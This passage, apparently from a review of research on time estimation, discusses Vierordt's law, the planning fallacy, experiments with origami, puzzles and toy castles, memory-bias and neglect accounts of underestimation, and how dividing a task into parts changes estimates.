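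Their explanation is a Bayesian model that applies the weighting formula to the logarithm of the duration on every trial. After each trial, the expected average moves part of the way towards the duration just observed. This expectation distorts estimates little when successive intervals are similar, but when they vary widely from trial to trial, it is usually wrong and makes short intervals seem longer and long ones shorter.

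The model reproduced Vierordt's errors closely with only one adjustable parameter. But Vierordt didn't publish the order of his trials, so Glasauer and Shi shuffled a matching set of durations 10,000 times and displayed the order that fitted best, which makes the close fit less impressive. The model also predicted that the errors would almost vanish if the same durations changed gradually, which could have proved false.

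To test it, they had 14 volunteers reproduce 400 durations between 0.4 and 1.9 seconds in random order, and the same 400 in an order that drifted slowly up and down. They measured the pull on a scale where 0 means that reproductions increase as much as the true durations do, and 1 means that they don't change with the true duration at all. The average was 0.447 for the random order and 0.092 for the drifting one. In the formula, the random-order average corresponds to giving the evidence a weight of about 0.55. Since both conditions used the same durations, their range can't explain the difference.

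Glasauer and Shi conclude that 150 years of research concerned an effect of an unnatural procedure. Nalborczyk, commenting on their study, concludes that randomisation can create effects unrelated to the mental processes researchers want to study. However, Glasauer and Shi's own results are a little less clear-cut. The model predicted a pull of only 0.011 for the drifting order, about an eighth of what they found, and they suggest that some participants also took the whole range into account. Sadibolova and Terhune (2022) review the wider literature in *The Temporal Context in Bayesian Models of Interval Timing* and likewise describe a pull from both the overall average and the preceding trials.

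*Time perception, attention, and memory* (Block and Gruber, 2014) describes a study conducted outside the laboratory, using everyday events that lasted from four seconds to more than an hour, such as waiting to use a cash machine or riding one stop on the underground. People overestimated the shorter events and slightly underestimated the longer ones. Unlike clicks in a laboratory experiment, these events were not presented in a shuffled series, although the researcher still chose which ones to compare.

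Vierordt really did make short intervals too long, even if he did so mostly because of the order of the trials. His law is therefore not an artefact in the same sense as the decorator's length effect, which exists only because of how someone sorted her jobs. How much order matters in ordinary work depends on whether people keep separate expectations for different kinds of task. A clerk may go from a two-minute letter to a two-hour report, as big a jump as any in the laboratory, but she knows which is which. Glasauer and Shi point out that in daily life different magnitudes usually come with different contexts. But the software professionals also knew that they were estimating two different tasks, and the first still influenced their estimate for the second.

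### Which studies survive the objection

The experiments that best withstand the objection are those in which researchers set the amount of work, then compared whole groups or one person's judgements at several set lengths. They include the paper-counting experiment, the office tasks in two sizes, and the timing studies. These experiments support the claim that people's estimates grow more slowly than the tasks do. They don't establish a single length at which overestimates become underestimates, because that length changes with the range of tasks and with anything else that raises or lowers the estimates.

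The criticism about trial order also doesn't apply to the office tasks, because each student did only the shorter tasks or only the longer ones. For the same reason, a pull towards the middle of the session's range of task lengths can't explain why students overestimated more in the shorter session. That pull alone would have produced a rough balance of overestimates and underestimates in both sessions. The difference might come from expectations the students brought with them, rounding, or a few minutes' padding.

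Records of finished projects provide weaker evidence, however many tasks they contain, if the estimate and the outcome are the only measures of size. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that such studies give no reliable evidence that size biases estimates, and that the sounder evidence from experiments is limited to small tasks. It is unknown whether the effect contributes to the overruns of large projects. An analyst could get closer to an answer with a separate measure of size, such as the number of features in a specification, if someone had counted them before the work began.

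None of this casts doubt on an average error calculated without sorting tasks by length. The thesis students' average delay of about three weeks still stands, because it includes both quick and slow theses.

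## Are unfamiliar tasks overestimated?

Thomas (2004) points out in *Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Task Completion Time Estimates* that the students in the thesis study had probably never written a thesis before. They finished about three weeks later than they expected, so people don't always overestimate how long unfamiliar work will take. But in several laboratory experiments, people allowed too much time for a new task, and allowed less as they gained practice.

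The two explanations of the planning fallacy make different predictions about new tasks. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation predicts that people will underestimate new tasks most, because they have no past durations to correct an optimistic plan. The memory-bias account predicts that the underestimation will disappear. Beginners wouldn't necessarily overestimate, though, since their guesses might vary widely, with some too high and some too low.

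The two predictions concern slightly different people. A fitter who has installed thirty kitchens may treat the next one as unique because the room has a sloping wall, and so ignore how long the others took, which is the mistake Kahneman and Tversky described. A man installing his first kitchen has no earlier jobs to consult. If he allows too much time, he shows that plans don't always make people optimistic, but not whether the experienced fitter uses his records.

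### Folding rabbits

In an experiment published in 2007, Roy and Christenfeld asked 45 students to make three origami rabbits each. The students had diagrams and a finished sample, but no clock or watch. After looking over the instructions, 23 of them predicted how long the job would take and then did it. The other 22 made the rabbits first and then estimated how long it had taken. An experimenter secretly timed everyone.

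The students who predicted their times gave a median estimate of 20 minutes and took a median of 11. Those who estimated afterwards gave a median of 10 minutes and had taken a median of 13.5. The average log proportional error was +0.096 for the predictions and −0.154 for the later estimates, and chance alone would rarely produce either result.

The direction of the prediction error is more certain than its size. A log error of +0.096 means that the typical student overestimated the time by about 25%, while comparing the median prediction with the median time gives 82%. Those medians may come from different students, and medians can be misleading when many people give the same round answer, as they did here with 20 minutes.

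Making a prediction may also have changed how fast the students worked. Those who had just predicted their time knew that the duration mattered, and they finished two and a half minutes sooner than the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but if they had taken as long as the others, their average log error would have been only about +0.01, which is barely an overestimate.

Roy and Christenfeld's larger experiment, with 544 students, varied practice directly. Each student made one, three or nine rabbits. Some then estimated how long those rabbits had taken, while others predicted how long three more would take and then made them.

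| Rabbits already made | Median time for three more (minutes) | Mean log proportional error, memories and predictions combined | Equivalent error | Average size of the error in predictions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | +0.033 | 8% too long | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.6 | −0.040 | 9% too short | 1.9 |
| 9 | 3.5 | −0.107 | 22% too short | 1.4 |

Practice shortened both memories and predictions, and Roy and Christenfeld found no detectable difference between the sizes of the two effects. Overall, predictions were about 3% too short and memories 15% too short, so the practised students' predictions probably fell short by less than 22%. Some students spent ten minutes on other tasks before answering, and this delay also shortened both kinds of estimate slightly.

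Task length can't explain the change in the predictions, because everyone was predicting the time for the same task, making three rabbits. Practice made the task quicker, so a tendency to overestimate short tasks would have pushed the error upwards, not downwards. Length may explain part of the change in the memories, since students who had made one rabbit were judging about four minutes of work and those who had made nine about 18.

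The predictions can't simply have been accurate memories scaled up or down. A student who took four minutes over her first rabbit and multiplied by three would have predicted 12 minutes, more than twice what such students needed. One who took 18 minutes over nine rabbits and divided by three would have predicted six, though such students needed only three and a half. The students' estimates were much lower. They may have remembered the earlier rabbits as quicker than they were, which is the memory-bias explanation, or they may have expected to speed up. Roy and Christenfeld mention that people may overestimate how much they have improved.

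Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011), in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, found that people who have just tried a new product expect to master it more slowly than they actually do. That fits the slight overestimate after one rabbit. But Billeter (2008) had found in his dissertation that people were overconfident before their first attempt, when they merely understood what the task involved. The students who had only read the origami instructions were in that position, yet they overestimated how long the task would take.

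### More biased but more accurate

The students who had made nine rabbits were the most biased in the experiment, but their predictions missed by the fewest minutes because practice reduced the scatter of their answers.

Suppose a job takes ten minutes. Four beginners guess 5, 8, 13 and 18 minutes, so their errors are −5, −2, +3 and +8. These average only +1, but the average size of an error is 4.5 minutes. Four experienced workers guess 7, 8, 8 and 9. Their errors average −2, which is a larger bias, but the average size of an error is also only 2 minutes. Squared errors show the two parts separately:

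average squared error = bias² + variance of the guesses

The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 1 + 24.5 = 25.5 for the beginners and 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 for the experienced workers. A manager can correct a consistent bias. If she adds two minutes to every experienced worker's guess, the average size of their errors falls to half a minute. Subtracting one minute from every beginner's guess also removes their bias, but leaves the average size of their errors at 4.5 minutes.

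The origami predictions improved less relative to the length of the task than they did in minutes, because practice also made the task shorter. The average error divided by the median time was about 53% after one rabbit, 41% after three and 40% after nine. On this rough measure, almost all the gain in accuracy came from the first few rabbits, while the bias continued to grow.

### Pianists, phones and runners

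*The Role of Learning in Remembered Duration* (Boltz, Kupperman and Dunne, 1998) had already reported the same shift in other skills. People learned a software package or built a model car over one, three or five trials, then judged how long the task had taken. They overestimated the time early in learning, were fairly accurate in the middle and underestimated it at the end. Tasks with more steps seemed longer, but only to people in the early stages. Perhaps beginners judge a task's length by counting its steps, while practised people experience the task as a few familiar stretches.

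Boltz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked novice and experienced pianists to estimate in advance how long they would take to play various melodies. The pianists overestimated the time for melodies they had learned recently and underestimated it for those they knew extremely well. Even the least familiar melodies were therefore ones they had already played. Tobin and Grondin (2015) report in *Prior task experience affects temporal prediction and estimation* that the experienced pianists were no better at predicting than the novices. They suggest that this may be because the pianists had to answer to the nearest 30 seconds, which could hide small differences.

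Tobin and Grondin's own study followed 85 runners in a five-kilometre race that took about 22 minutes on average. Runners who competed at provincial or national level predicted times that were an average of 1.2% too short, and amateurs predicted times that were an average of 3.9% too long. Ignoring direction, the average error was 1.8% for the experts and 5.2% for the amateurs. The bias changed direction with experience, as it did for the rabbits, but the experts' bias was tiny. Runners often train with a watch, so an expert can recall a measured time instead of an impression. The race also offered prizes for the best predictions, and few jobs offer such prizes.

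Experienced people can also underestimate how long a task will take a beginner. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds had people predict how long beginners would need for simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. The more expert the forecasters were, the more they underestimated. The planning fallacy concerns predictions about one's own work, so this is a different error. It matters to organisations that ask their most experienced person for an estimate and then give the job to a newcomer. It also means that experts' short estimates can't all come from exaggerating their own improvement.

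### Unfamiliar or merely short?

Folding three origami rabbits takes a few minutes, and people often overestimate how long such short tasks take, even when they know them well. Thomas's experiments show how strong that tendency can be. He asked 60 students to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the puzzle can be solved in as few as seven moves.

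Twenty of the students spent two minutes practising the puzzle, 20 spent two minutes looking at it and planning their moves, and 20 did an unrelated word task. Those without experience predicted 61.7 seconds on average and took 21.7. Those who had practised predicted 23.9 and took 14.8, and those who had planned predicted 19.2 and took 12.3. Both kinds of experience made the overestimate much smaller but didn't eliminate it. Almost a third of the students answered in whole minutes, which guarantees an overestimate of a 20-second task.

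A purely memory-based explanation does not easily account for the planning group. These students had never physically solved the puzzle, so they had no past performance to misremember. Yet they overestimated their times by about 57%, close to the 61% for students who had practised. Knowing what the task involved seems to have helped as much as having done it.

*Exploring the time prediction process* (Thomas, Newstead and Handley, 2003) reports less bias in related experiments with four and five disks than with three. Across the nine experiments in his dissertation, Thomas found some overestimation on tasks of up to four or five minutes, and mostly underestimation on tasks of eight to 16 minutes. Many of these tasks were new to the students, so novelty alone can't have determined whether they overestimated or underestimated.

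A fairer test would compare a familiar and an unfamiliar task of similar length. Thomas and König (2018), in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, came close, although they designed their experiments to study something else. In the first of two sessions, students either built a toy castle from pictorial instructions or formatted an essay to match a printed copy. Formatting is routine work for students, unlike building a toy castle. The table shows the averages from that session for each of the three experiments. Each percentage is the average of the individual students' errors.

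| Experiment | Task | Predicted (minutes) | Taken (minutes) | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Castle of 68 pieces | 20.5 | 18.8 | +16% |
| 1 | Essay | 15.6 | 33.8 | −50% |
| 2 | Castle tower of 164 pieces | 26.0 | 29.8 | −5% |
| 2 | Essay | 27.6 | 42.4 | −29% |
| 3 | Castle tower of 164 pieces | 20.7 | 26.3 | −16% |
| 3 | Shorter essay | 19.5 | 28.6 | −30% |

The students underestimated the familiar task more than the unfamiliar one in all three experiments. But they didn't reliably overestimate the unfamiliar task, the castle. Their only statistically significant error on it was an underestimate, in the third experiment. That experiment also offers the best comparison, because the two tasks took about equally long. In it, the difference between the errors was only just significant on a one-tailed test.

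Even when the castle and essay tasks are equally long, they differ in more than familiarity. The original essay needed 200 changes, some as small as italicising a word, and that work may be slower than it looks. If so, people would underestimate how long it takes even if they had never formatted anything. The origami experiment avoids this problem because all the participants made predictions about the same task.

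A week later, all the students formatted the essay. Those who had done it before overestimated their time by 4% to 8% on average, which is within the range of chance. Those who had built the castle underestimated it by 14% to 46%. One repetition therefore removed an underestimate, whereas practice with rabbits had produced one. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the repeaters' predictions were accurate mainly as a result of faster work. In the third experiment, both groups predicted about 24 minutes, but the repeaters took 22.7 and the newcomers took 31.4. The repeaters predicted a clearly longer time than the newcomers only in the first experiment.

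Telling students exactly how long they had taken in the first session made no detectable difference to their errors in the second, and misjudging the castle did not seem to help them with the essay. However, Koenig, Wirz and colleagues (2014) found in *The Effects of Previous Misestimation of Task Duration* that people who judged the length of one task after finishing it underestimated a different task less. So some of what people learn from a bad estimate may carry over to unrelated work, but the evidence is mixed.

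### What beginners compare the task with

A lack of memories could explain why beginners don't underestimate, but not why they sometimes overestimate. They may do so out of caution. In *The Effects of Prior Experience on Estimating the Duration of Simple Tasks* (Thomas, Handley and Newstead, 2004), 15 students solved six sets of anagrams and overestimated the time by about a quarter on average. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the students were unsure what the next set would involve, and may have named a longer time to avoid looking incompetent.

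The length of the experimental session may also affect predictions. Roy and Christenfeld suggest that a student who knows the session can't last more than an hour may treat that hour as an upper limit and guess somewhere below it. That limit is far too high for an 11-minute task, but students can replace it with a lower one as they gain practice. A first-time author has no such session, so if this explains the long predictions for the rabbits, it gives no reason to expect long predictions for books.

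People also seem to judge how long a task will take by the length of the one they have just done. In *The Impact of Prior Task Experience on Bias in Predictions of Duration* (Thomas, Newstead and Handley, 2004), students predicted how long they would need to build a toy castle. Those who had just built a single wall, which took about half a minute, predicted 7.3 minutes and took 9.3. Those who had just built half the castle predicted 9.2 minutes and took 8.3, though chance could explain this overestimate.

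This could mean that building half the castle taught them more about it. But a second experiment suggests that the length of the earlier task also matters. In it, 28 students built the wall first and 28 solved the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, which took about as long but taught them nothing about castles. Both groups then underestimated the castle's building time by similar amounts, predicting about 7 minutes and taking about 10. Thomas and colleagues argue that this was anchoring, meaning the students started from the length of the short task and didn't adjust upwards enough. Two other groups in the first experiment built the whole castle first, but the paper gives only their results for the shorter task that followed, so it doesn't show what people predicted for the castle without a short task beforehand.

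People can also overestimate the duration of a short task after doing a longer one, as Thomas, Handley and Newstead found in *The role of prior task experience in temporal misestimation*. The software professionals' estimates for a medium-sized job likewise depended on whether they had first estimated a large job or a small one. A beginner's error may therefore depend less on how new the task is than on the duration they compare it with.

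### Unfamiliar work that takes longer

The longest task in Thomas and König's experiments took about 42 minutes. Evidence about longer unfamiliar tasks comes mostly from studies that didn't compare them with familiar versions. The clearest case is the thesis, which the students badly underestimated. But they were predicting when they would finish rather than how long they would work, and they had already written many shorter essays. People also underestimated how long it would take to assemble a computer stand, which took just over an hour, and probably few of them had built that model before.

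Byram, who ran the computer-stand study, also found that people underestimated how long paper folding would take, as Thomas and colleagues note in their anagram paper. Paper folding closely resembles the task that Roy and Christenfeld's beginners overestimated. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Byram offered some participants money for finishing quickly, which increased the underestimates. Still, they suggest that the 20-minute prediction for the rabbits may not be typical, even for origami.

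Large projects also differ from origami because much of the work may be unknown at the start. The rabbit-makers had a diagram of every fold and a finished rabbit to look at. Suppose a woman organising her first conference lists jobs that will take 40 hours and allows 50. She doesn't know that she will also have to arrange insurance, write a safety plan and help speakers with their visas, which will take another 25 hours. She has overestimated the work on her list by 25%, but her estimate for the whole conference is 23% too low. An experienced organiser might underestimate each job and still get closer to the total, because she knows what belongs on the list.

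The first-time organiser would have to allow for jobs she can't name, and the rabbit experiments don't show whether people allow enough time for those. Anchoring gives another reason to expect an underestimate. Thomas and colleagues point out in their castle paper that people who take on a large project have usually done smaller ones of the same kind, but rarely another as large. If they base their estimate on those smaller jobs and adjust too little, they will predict too little time. None of these experiments tested this on real projects, but it could explain why a student who has written many essays underestimates how long a thesis will take.

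## Do people underestimate because they misremember past tasks?

Most tasks resemble something a person has done before, so people can usually base a prediction on how long a similar task took. According to the memory-bias account, which Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie set out in 2005, people who haven't timed their work usually remember it as taking less time than it did, so their predictions are also too short.

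People clearly lack records of how long past tasks took. Even those who estimate software projects for a living rarely know how long similar projects lasted. Experiments in which people finish a task and then say how long it took also provide plenty of evidence that people remember tasks as shorter than they were. The main dispute is whether people base their predictions on those memories.

On the log scale, the error in a prediction can be split between memory and everything else. If the new task takes as long as the old one did, then:

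log(predicted ÷ actual) = log(remembered ÷ actual) + log(predicted ÷ remembered)

A man mows his lawn in 60 minutes, remembers it as 45, and predicts 45 for next week. If the job takes 60 minutes again, his log error is −0.125, all of it from memory. If he also expects a new blade to make him faster and predicts 40 minutes, the error grows to −0.176, with −0.125 from memory and −0.051 from his mistaken expectation about the blade. On Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, he might remember the full 60 minutes and still predict 40, because he is thinking about the blade instead of last week.

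The memory-bias account doesn't require people to be optimists. As the 2014 opinion article *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* argues, they may be wrong about the future because they are wrong about the past. If so, they should overestimate how long a task will take when they remember past tasks as longer than they were, as Roy and Christenfeld found for tasks of less than two minutes.

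### Why a memory might be too short

People can misremember a duration by forgetting part of the task. Someone who recalls moving house may leave out the hour he spent looking for packing tape. But in many experiments people underestimate how long a task took even moments after finishing it, when they have had almost no time to forget any of it. So they must remember the whole task but think it took less time than it did.

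One explanation is that people judge a past duration by how much they remember of it. Robert Ornstein proposed in 1969 that remembered duration is proportional to how much information a person has stored about the period. Forsyth and Burt describe this idea as the dominant explanation for many years. A related proposal is that remembered duration depends on the number of changes of context instead of details. On either view, an afternoon of errands in five shops should seem longer in retrospect than an afternoon of typing at one desk.

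Practice could reduce how much of a task people store in memory. Someone making pastry for the first time remembers weighing the flour, rubbing in the butter, adding too much water and starting again. An experienced baker has merged these steps into one routine, so she has less to remember and the same half hour seems shorter to her. This would explain why students' estimates in the origami experiments shrank as they folded more rabbits. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones compared people who did a task with people who only watched. Being involved in the task didn't seem to cause the error, so they also favoured an explanation based on memory storage.

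Other explanations fit the effect of practice equally well. Beginners may have to work harder to shut out distractions, and this effort makes a period seem longer. Practised people may recall a task more easily and take the ease as a sign that it was short. Another theory wrongly predicts that beginners will underestimate most, because they have to concentrate and time seems shorter when people attend closely to a task. But psychologists developed that theory for intervals of less than a second, and it may not apply to memories of several minutes.

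Forsyth and Burt doubt that stored information matters much outside the laboratory. They cite a 1991 study in which Burt and Kemp tested Ornstein's idea on real events and found no support for it. They point out that a person remembers less about a holiday after ten years but doesn't come to believe that it was shorter. That is a good objection to Ornstein, but holidays are an easy case, because people can remember that they went away for a fortnight even after they forget what they did, and they have no such figure to remember for a morning's filing. In the origami experiments, a ten-minute delay did shorten estimates, but it explained less than 1% of the variation in people's errors, about a tenth as much as practice did.

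### Testing whether memory causes the error

If people mispredict how long tasks take because they misremember past ones, their memories and predictions should err in the same direction. But rounding could also produce this pattern, because someone who calls a three-minute job "five minutes" beforehand may well call it that afterwards too.

Thomas and colleagues came closer to showing a causal link in their anagram study. How accurately people predicted their time on the next set of anagrams depended on how far they had misjudged their time on the previous set. But some people may give longer answers than others to any question about time, which would also link the two errors. To rule that out, a researcher has to change how long people believe a past task took and see whether their predictions change.

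*Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) describes three experiments that tested whether people predict better when told how long a task took in the past. In one, students counted paper, and in another they wrote essays. Before predicting, these students learned how long they had actually taken on a similar task. In the third, people recruited at places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned how long a task had taken other people on average. The information made predictions more accurate in all three experiments.

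This is good evidence that a record helps, but weaker evidence that bad memories were the problem, because Kahneman and Tversky would have expected the same result. Telling a student that she took 14 minutes last time corrects her memory if she thought it was 10, but it also makes her think about last time, which she might not have done otherwise. The experiment with other people's times fits Kahneman and Tversky's advice particularly well, since those times provide an outside view but can't correct anyone's memory of their own past.

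Thomas and König report that the durations in these experiments helped only when they were accurate. This seems to favour the memory-bias account, but it also fits the view that people neglect their memories, since someone who usually ignores the past would still go wrong by relying on a false figure. A better comparison would give one group the true duration and ask another to recall it. Both groups should improve if people merely neglect their memories, but only the group given the true duration should improve if the memories are wrong.

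### When the true duration made no difference

Thomas and König's own experiments with essays and toy castles did not reproduce the benefit. Only their third experiment compared students who learned their true time for the first task with students who didn't. Each group had 20 students, and the table gives their averages for the essay in the second session.

| Task a week earlier | Learned their true time? | Predicted (minutes) | Taken (minutes) | Average percentage error |
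|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same essay | No | 25.0 | 24.1 | +2% |
| Same essay | Yes | 22.2 | 21.3 | +6% |
| Castle | No | 23.1 | 32.2 | −27% |
| Castle | Yes | 25.5 | 30.6 | −16% |

Knowing the true time could barely improve the estimates of students who repeated the essay, since those who weren't given it were already only 2% out. For the other students, the true time was for a castle, and there is no obvious reason why that would help them estimate how long formatting an essay would take. So the experiment provides little evidence about whether a record helps people who would otherwise underestimate a familiar task.

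It does show how easily a low prediction can be mistaken for a sign that people remember the task as shorter than it was. Both groups of repeaters predicted less time than they had needed the week before. A bad memory could explain this in the group without a record of their time. But those who knew their true time also predicted less, presumably because they expected to be faster, and they were. Any comparison of a prediction with an earlier performance has this problem unless the researcher knows how much people improve in between.

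The reasons Thomas and König's students gave don't fit well with the idea that people ignore the past. After predicting, 85% of those who had formatted the essay before said that they had based their prediction on the first task, as did 60% of those who had built the castle. Buehler and colleagues' students, by contrast, rarely mentioned the past when they thought aloud. The setting may explain the difference. Thomas and König's students had come back to the same laboratory after a week to do another timed task, which must have reminded them of the previous visit, whereas a student planning an assignment at home has no such reminder.

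People who say they used a past duration to make a prediction don't necessarily use the number. In Thomas and König's second experiment, every student learned the true time for the first task, and half of them had to recall it a week later, just before predicting. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the true times. Yet among those about to repeat the essay, predictions barely correlated with the times they had just recalled (−0.11). In the third experiment, predictions for the repeated essay followed the earlier times closely, with a correlation of 0.87 for students who knew them and 0.68 for those who didn't. Thomas and König find the discrepancy hard to explain, and with 20 people in a group, some of it may be chance.

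### Learning from a bad estimate

A person with no record can still notice that a job took longer than she expected. In *The effects of previous misestimation of task duration on estimating future task duration*, König, Wirz and colleagues tested whether noticing this helps people predict how long a different job will take. They analysed results from 63 students at a Swiss university, who assembled an 81-piece Lego bird of prey and coloured in a dinosaur to match a finished copy. Some did the bird first and others the dinosaur. Everyone predicted how long each task would take, but only half also had to say how long the first task had taken once they finished it. Answering took them about ten seconds, and the experimenter didn't tell them whether they were right.

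The students who answered this question had underestimated the first task by 42% but underestimated the second by only 15%, a large change for a ten-second question. The others underestimated the first task by 36% and the second by 28%. The improvement was statistically reliable only in the group that looked back. Part of the contrast arises because that group's first estimates were further off, and the difference between the groups on the second task wasn't statistically reliable by itself.

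The memory-bias account doesn't predict this result. The two tasks were quite different, so a student's memory of how long the bird took, right or wrong, shouldn't have told him how long a dinosaur takes to colour. König and colleagues conclude that the account explains some errors in predicting durations but not all of them. They suggest that the question led students to realise they had been too optimistic, or at least made them more careful.

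They also offer another possible explanation, that students used their answer as a starting point for the next prediction. In trial runs the two tasks took about equally long, 25 minutes for the bird and 23 for the dinosaur. A student who had just said "23 minutes" could therefore repeat that number and be almost exactly right, without learning anything about her own optimism. A second task that lasted two hours would help distinguish the explanations. Greater caution should still lengthen the prediction, but a starting point of 23 minutes should pull it down.

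The trial run for the Lego bird allows a direct comparison of memory and prediction. The 19 participants predicted 16.7 minutes on average, took 25.3, and afterwards thought they had taken 22.6. Their predictions were 34% too short. Their memories were also too short, as Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie describe, but only by 11%. If they had used those memories to predict the time for a second bird that took just as long to build, their error would have been about a third as large.

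Remembering a task as shorter than it was does make it harder to learn from finishing late. These people overran by 8.6 minutes on average, but going by their memories, the overrun would have been only 5.9 minutes. Someone who remembered the task as taking the predicted 16.7 minutes would have noticed no error and had no reason to predict differently next time.

### Remembering one task or knowing what is usual

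The memory-bias account also conflicts with Forsyth and Burt's view that people recall how long a kind of task usually takes, not how long one past task took. On their view, if you ask someone how long last Tuesday's trip to the shop took, he starts from the usual ten minutes and adds a few because he remembers a queue. Burt found in 1993 that the accuracy of such estimates depended on how typical the event was and how well people could use their memory of it to adjust. People can't make that adjustment when they predict, because they don't yet know about the queue.

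This disagreement is narrower than it looks because, under the memory-bias account, people may also start from a general estimate of how long such tasks take. If that estimate is too low, their predictions will be too short whether or not they recall a particular occasion.

Forsyth and Burt think people often remember durations accurately. They cite Burt, Kemp and Conway (2001), who asked people how long events in their own lives had lasted and asked again ten years later. The answers were highly accurate and hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to remember durations as shorter than they were. However, people can often work out how long a life event lasted from dates, such as when they moved to a city and when they left. The memory-bias account is about work that nobody dated or timed, such as ironing a shirt.

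Their other argument is that separate, faulty memories should produce widely scattered estimates, but the students in their office experiments mostly gave multiples of five minutes. This is less convincing, because the clustering reflects how people answer rather than what they remember. They can round any number just before they say it.

The reconstruction account also implies, though Forsyth and Burt don't say so, that a person can know the usual duration of a task perfectly and still predict too little time in total, because the usual duration can be shorter than the average, as with the drive to work. An academic who allows her usual three hours for every paper she reviews will fall behind when one of them contains a subtle mistake, even though she remembers correctly how long a review usually takes.

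### The case for neglect

Griffin and Buehler, who had both worked on the thesis study, published a comment on the memory-bias paper in 2005. McKenzie and his co-authors replied with *The broad applicability of memory bias and its coexistence with the planning fallacy*. As the title indicates, they didn't claim that memory bias was the only cause. König and colleagues cite the reply as consistent with their view that memory bias explains only some of the errors.

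The best evidence for neglect comes from an experiment by Buehler and colleagues (1994), which Friesdorf (2020) describes in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, a dissertation that Buehler supervised. Students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. One group only made the prediction. A second group first reported how far ahead of their deadlines they had usually finished similar work, and was asked to keep this in mind when predicting. A third group made the same report, but also worked out when they would finish if they were as far ahead of the deadline as usual, and described a plausible way this could happen.

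Only the students who had to connect their past experience with the present assignment became less optimistic. Those who merely recalled their usual finishing times predicted the same dates as those who weren't asked about the past. So the students could remember useful information, but they didn't apply it until the researchers made them. Since nobody corrected their memories, applying them would have changed nothing if they had been as optimistic as the predictions.

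In the experiment, the predictions of the students who became more realistic didn't correlate with the past finishing times they had reported. These students seem to have taken away a general warning rather than a number, or perhaps describing how they might finish at their usual time made delay easier to imagine. Using the past reduced the average error, but it didn't make their predictions correlate better with when they actually finished. The past times were only weakly related to the new ones, so even a student who remembered them perfectly and relied on them entirely couldn't have predicted her own date very well.

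Friesdorf asked more directly whether people know that they run late. In two studies with 322 participants, she had them report how long before or after their own predictions they usually finished. On average they said slightly after. They may have understated the delay, since people can misremember a prediction as well as an outcome. But they correctly remembered finishing late, and this didn't make them predict later dates for their current project.

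Friesdorf then tried reference class forecasting, a method that planners developed for large construction projects. The forecaster picks a group of similar past projects, lists their outcomes, and places the new project among them. Planners can take the outcomes from records, but Friesdorf's participants had to rely on their memories of their own projects. She ran four studies with 1,425 people, and the method reduced optimism in three of them. If participants had badly misremembered their finishing times, the method should have done little good.

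### Hours of work and missed dates

Friesdorf argues that these results may not conflict with the memory-bias account, because the two may concern different kinds of memory. Roy and his colleagues mostly studied tasks that people finished in one sitting, often within 15 minutes, and asked how long the work had taken. Buehler and his colleagues studied assignments spread over days or weeks, and asked when people had finished. A student may not know how many hours an essay took but clearly remember handing it in at two in the morning on the day it was due. Friesdorf adds that few studies have tested memory for longer tasks, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

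The memory-bias account is therefore most convincing for working time on familiar tasks, such as counting paper. Interruptions don't affect the working time, people have only an impression of how long the task took before, and they predict better when told the true duration. The account explains much less about finishing dates. For example, the woman who submitted her expenses claim three days late had correctly estimated that the work would take two hours.

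Even a serious error in remembering how many hours a task takes usually explains little of a delay in finishing it. For example, someone might remember a report that takes eight hours as a six-hour job, plan to finish it on Wednesday and finish it the following Monday. His memory error accounts for two hours of the delay. The rest comes from meetings, other people's requests and two days when he never opened the file. He could have remembered the eight hours correctly and still finished on Monday.

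The exception is someone who works up to a deadline. If the same man has to send the report by midnight and believes it takes six hours, he will start at six in the evening and finish at two, missing the deadline because he misremembered. A written record of the eight hours would have made him start at four. It would not have helped in the case where he lost two days by not opening the file. For that, he needed a record of when he finished his earlier reports, rather than how long he worked on them.

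## What happens to an estimate when a task is divided into parts?

People who have no record of earlier work can still try to improve an estimate by dividing the task. Unpacking means listing a task's parts before giving one estimate for the whole, and segmentation means estimating each part separately and adding up the estimates. A man cooking dinner for eight unpacks the task if he writes down "shopping, chopping, cooking, laying the table" and then estimates three hours for the whole dinner. He segments it if he allows 60 minutes for the shopping, 30 for the chopping, 75 for the cooking and 20 for the table, and adds these up to get 185 minutes, whether or not that total feels right to him.

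Both methods usually make estimates longer. This helps people who would otherwise allow too little time, but makes estimates worse for those who would have allowed enough anyway. Experiments on dividing a task also avoid the problem of sorting jobs by length, since the work is the same whether or not someone divides it.

### Naming the parts

Kruger and Evans proposed in 2004 that people underestimate how long tasks take partly because they don't think through everything a task involves. In one of their experiments, described in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014), participants predicted how many days they would take to complete their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed the people they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates overall than those who answered directly. Kruger and Evans also studied getting ready for a date and formatting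 a document to match a printed copy, so their tasks ranged from minutes of continuous work to errands spread over days.

They took their explanation from support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. According to the theory, people judge how likely something is by the strength of the evidence, or support, that comes to mind. When asked how likely it is that a person died of disease, for example, they think of cancer or a heart attack. If the question also mentions diabetes, influenza and pneumonia, they consider causes they would have overlooked, so they judge death from disease to be more likely, although the event is the same.

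A version of the theory that Rottenstreich and Tversky published in 1997 puts this in a formula. If A is made up of two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, and s stands for support, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

On the left, a person judges the whole by a single name. In the middle, the person still makes one judgement but hears the parts named, and on the right, the person judges each part separately. If estimated time replaces support, the step from left to middle is unpacking and the step from middle to right is segmentation. The man's estimate should be lowest when he thinks only of "dinner", higher when he sees the list, and highest when he adds up four separate estimates.

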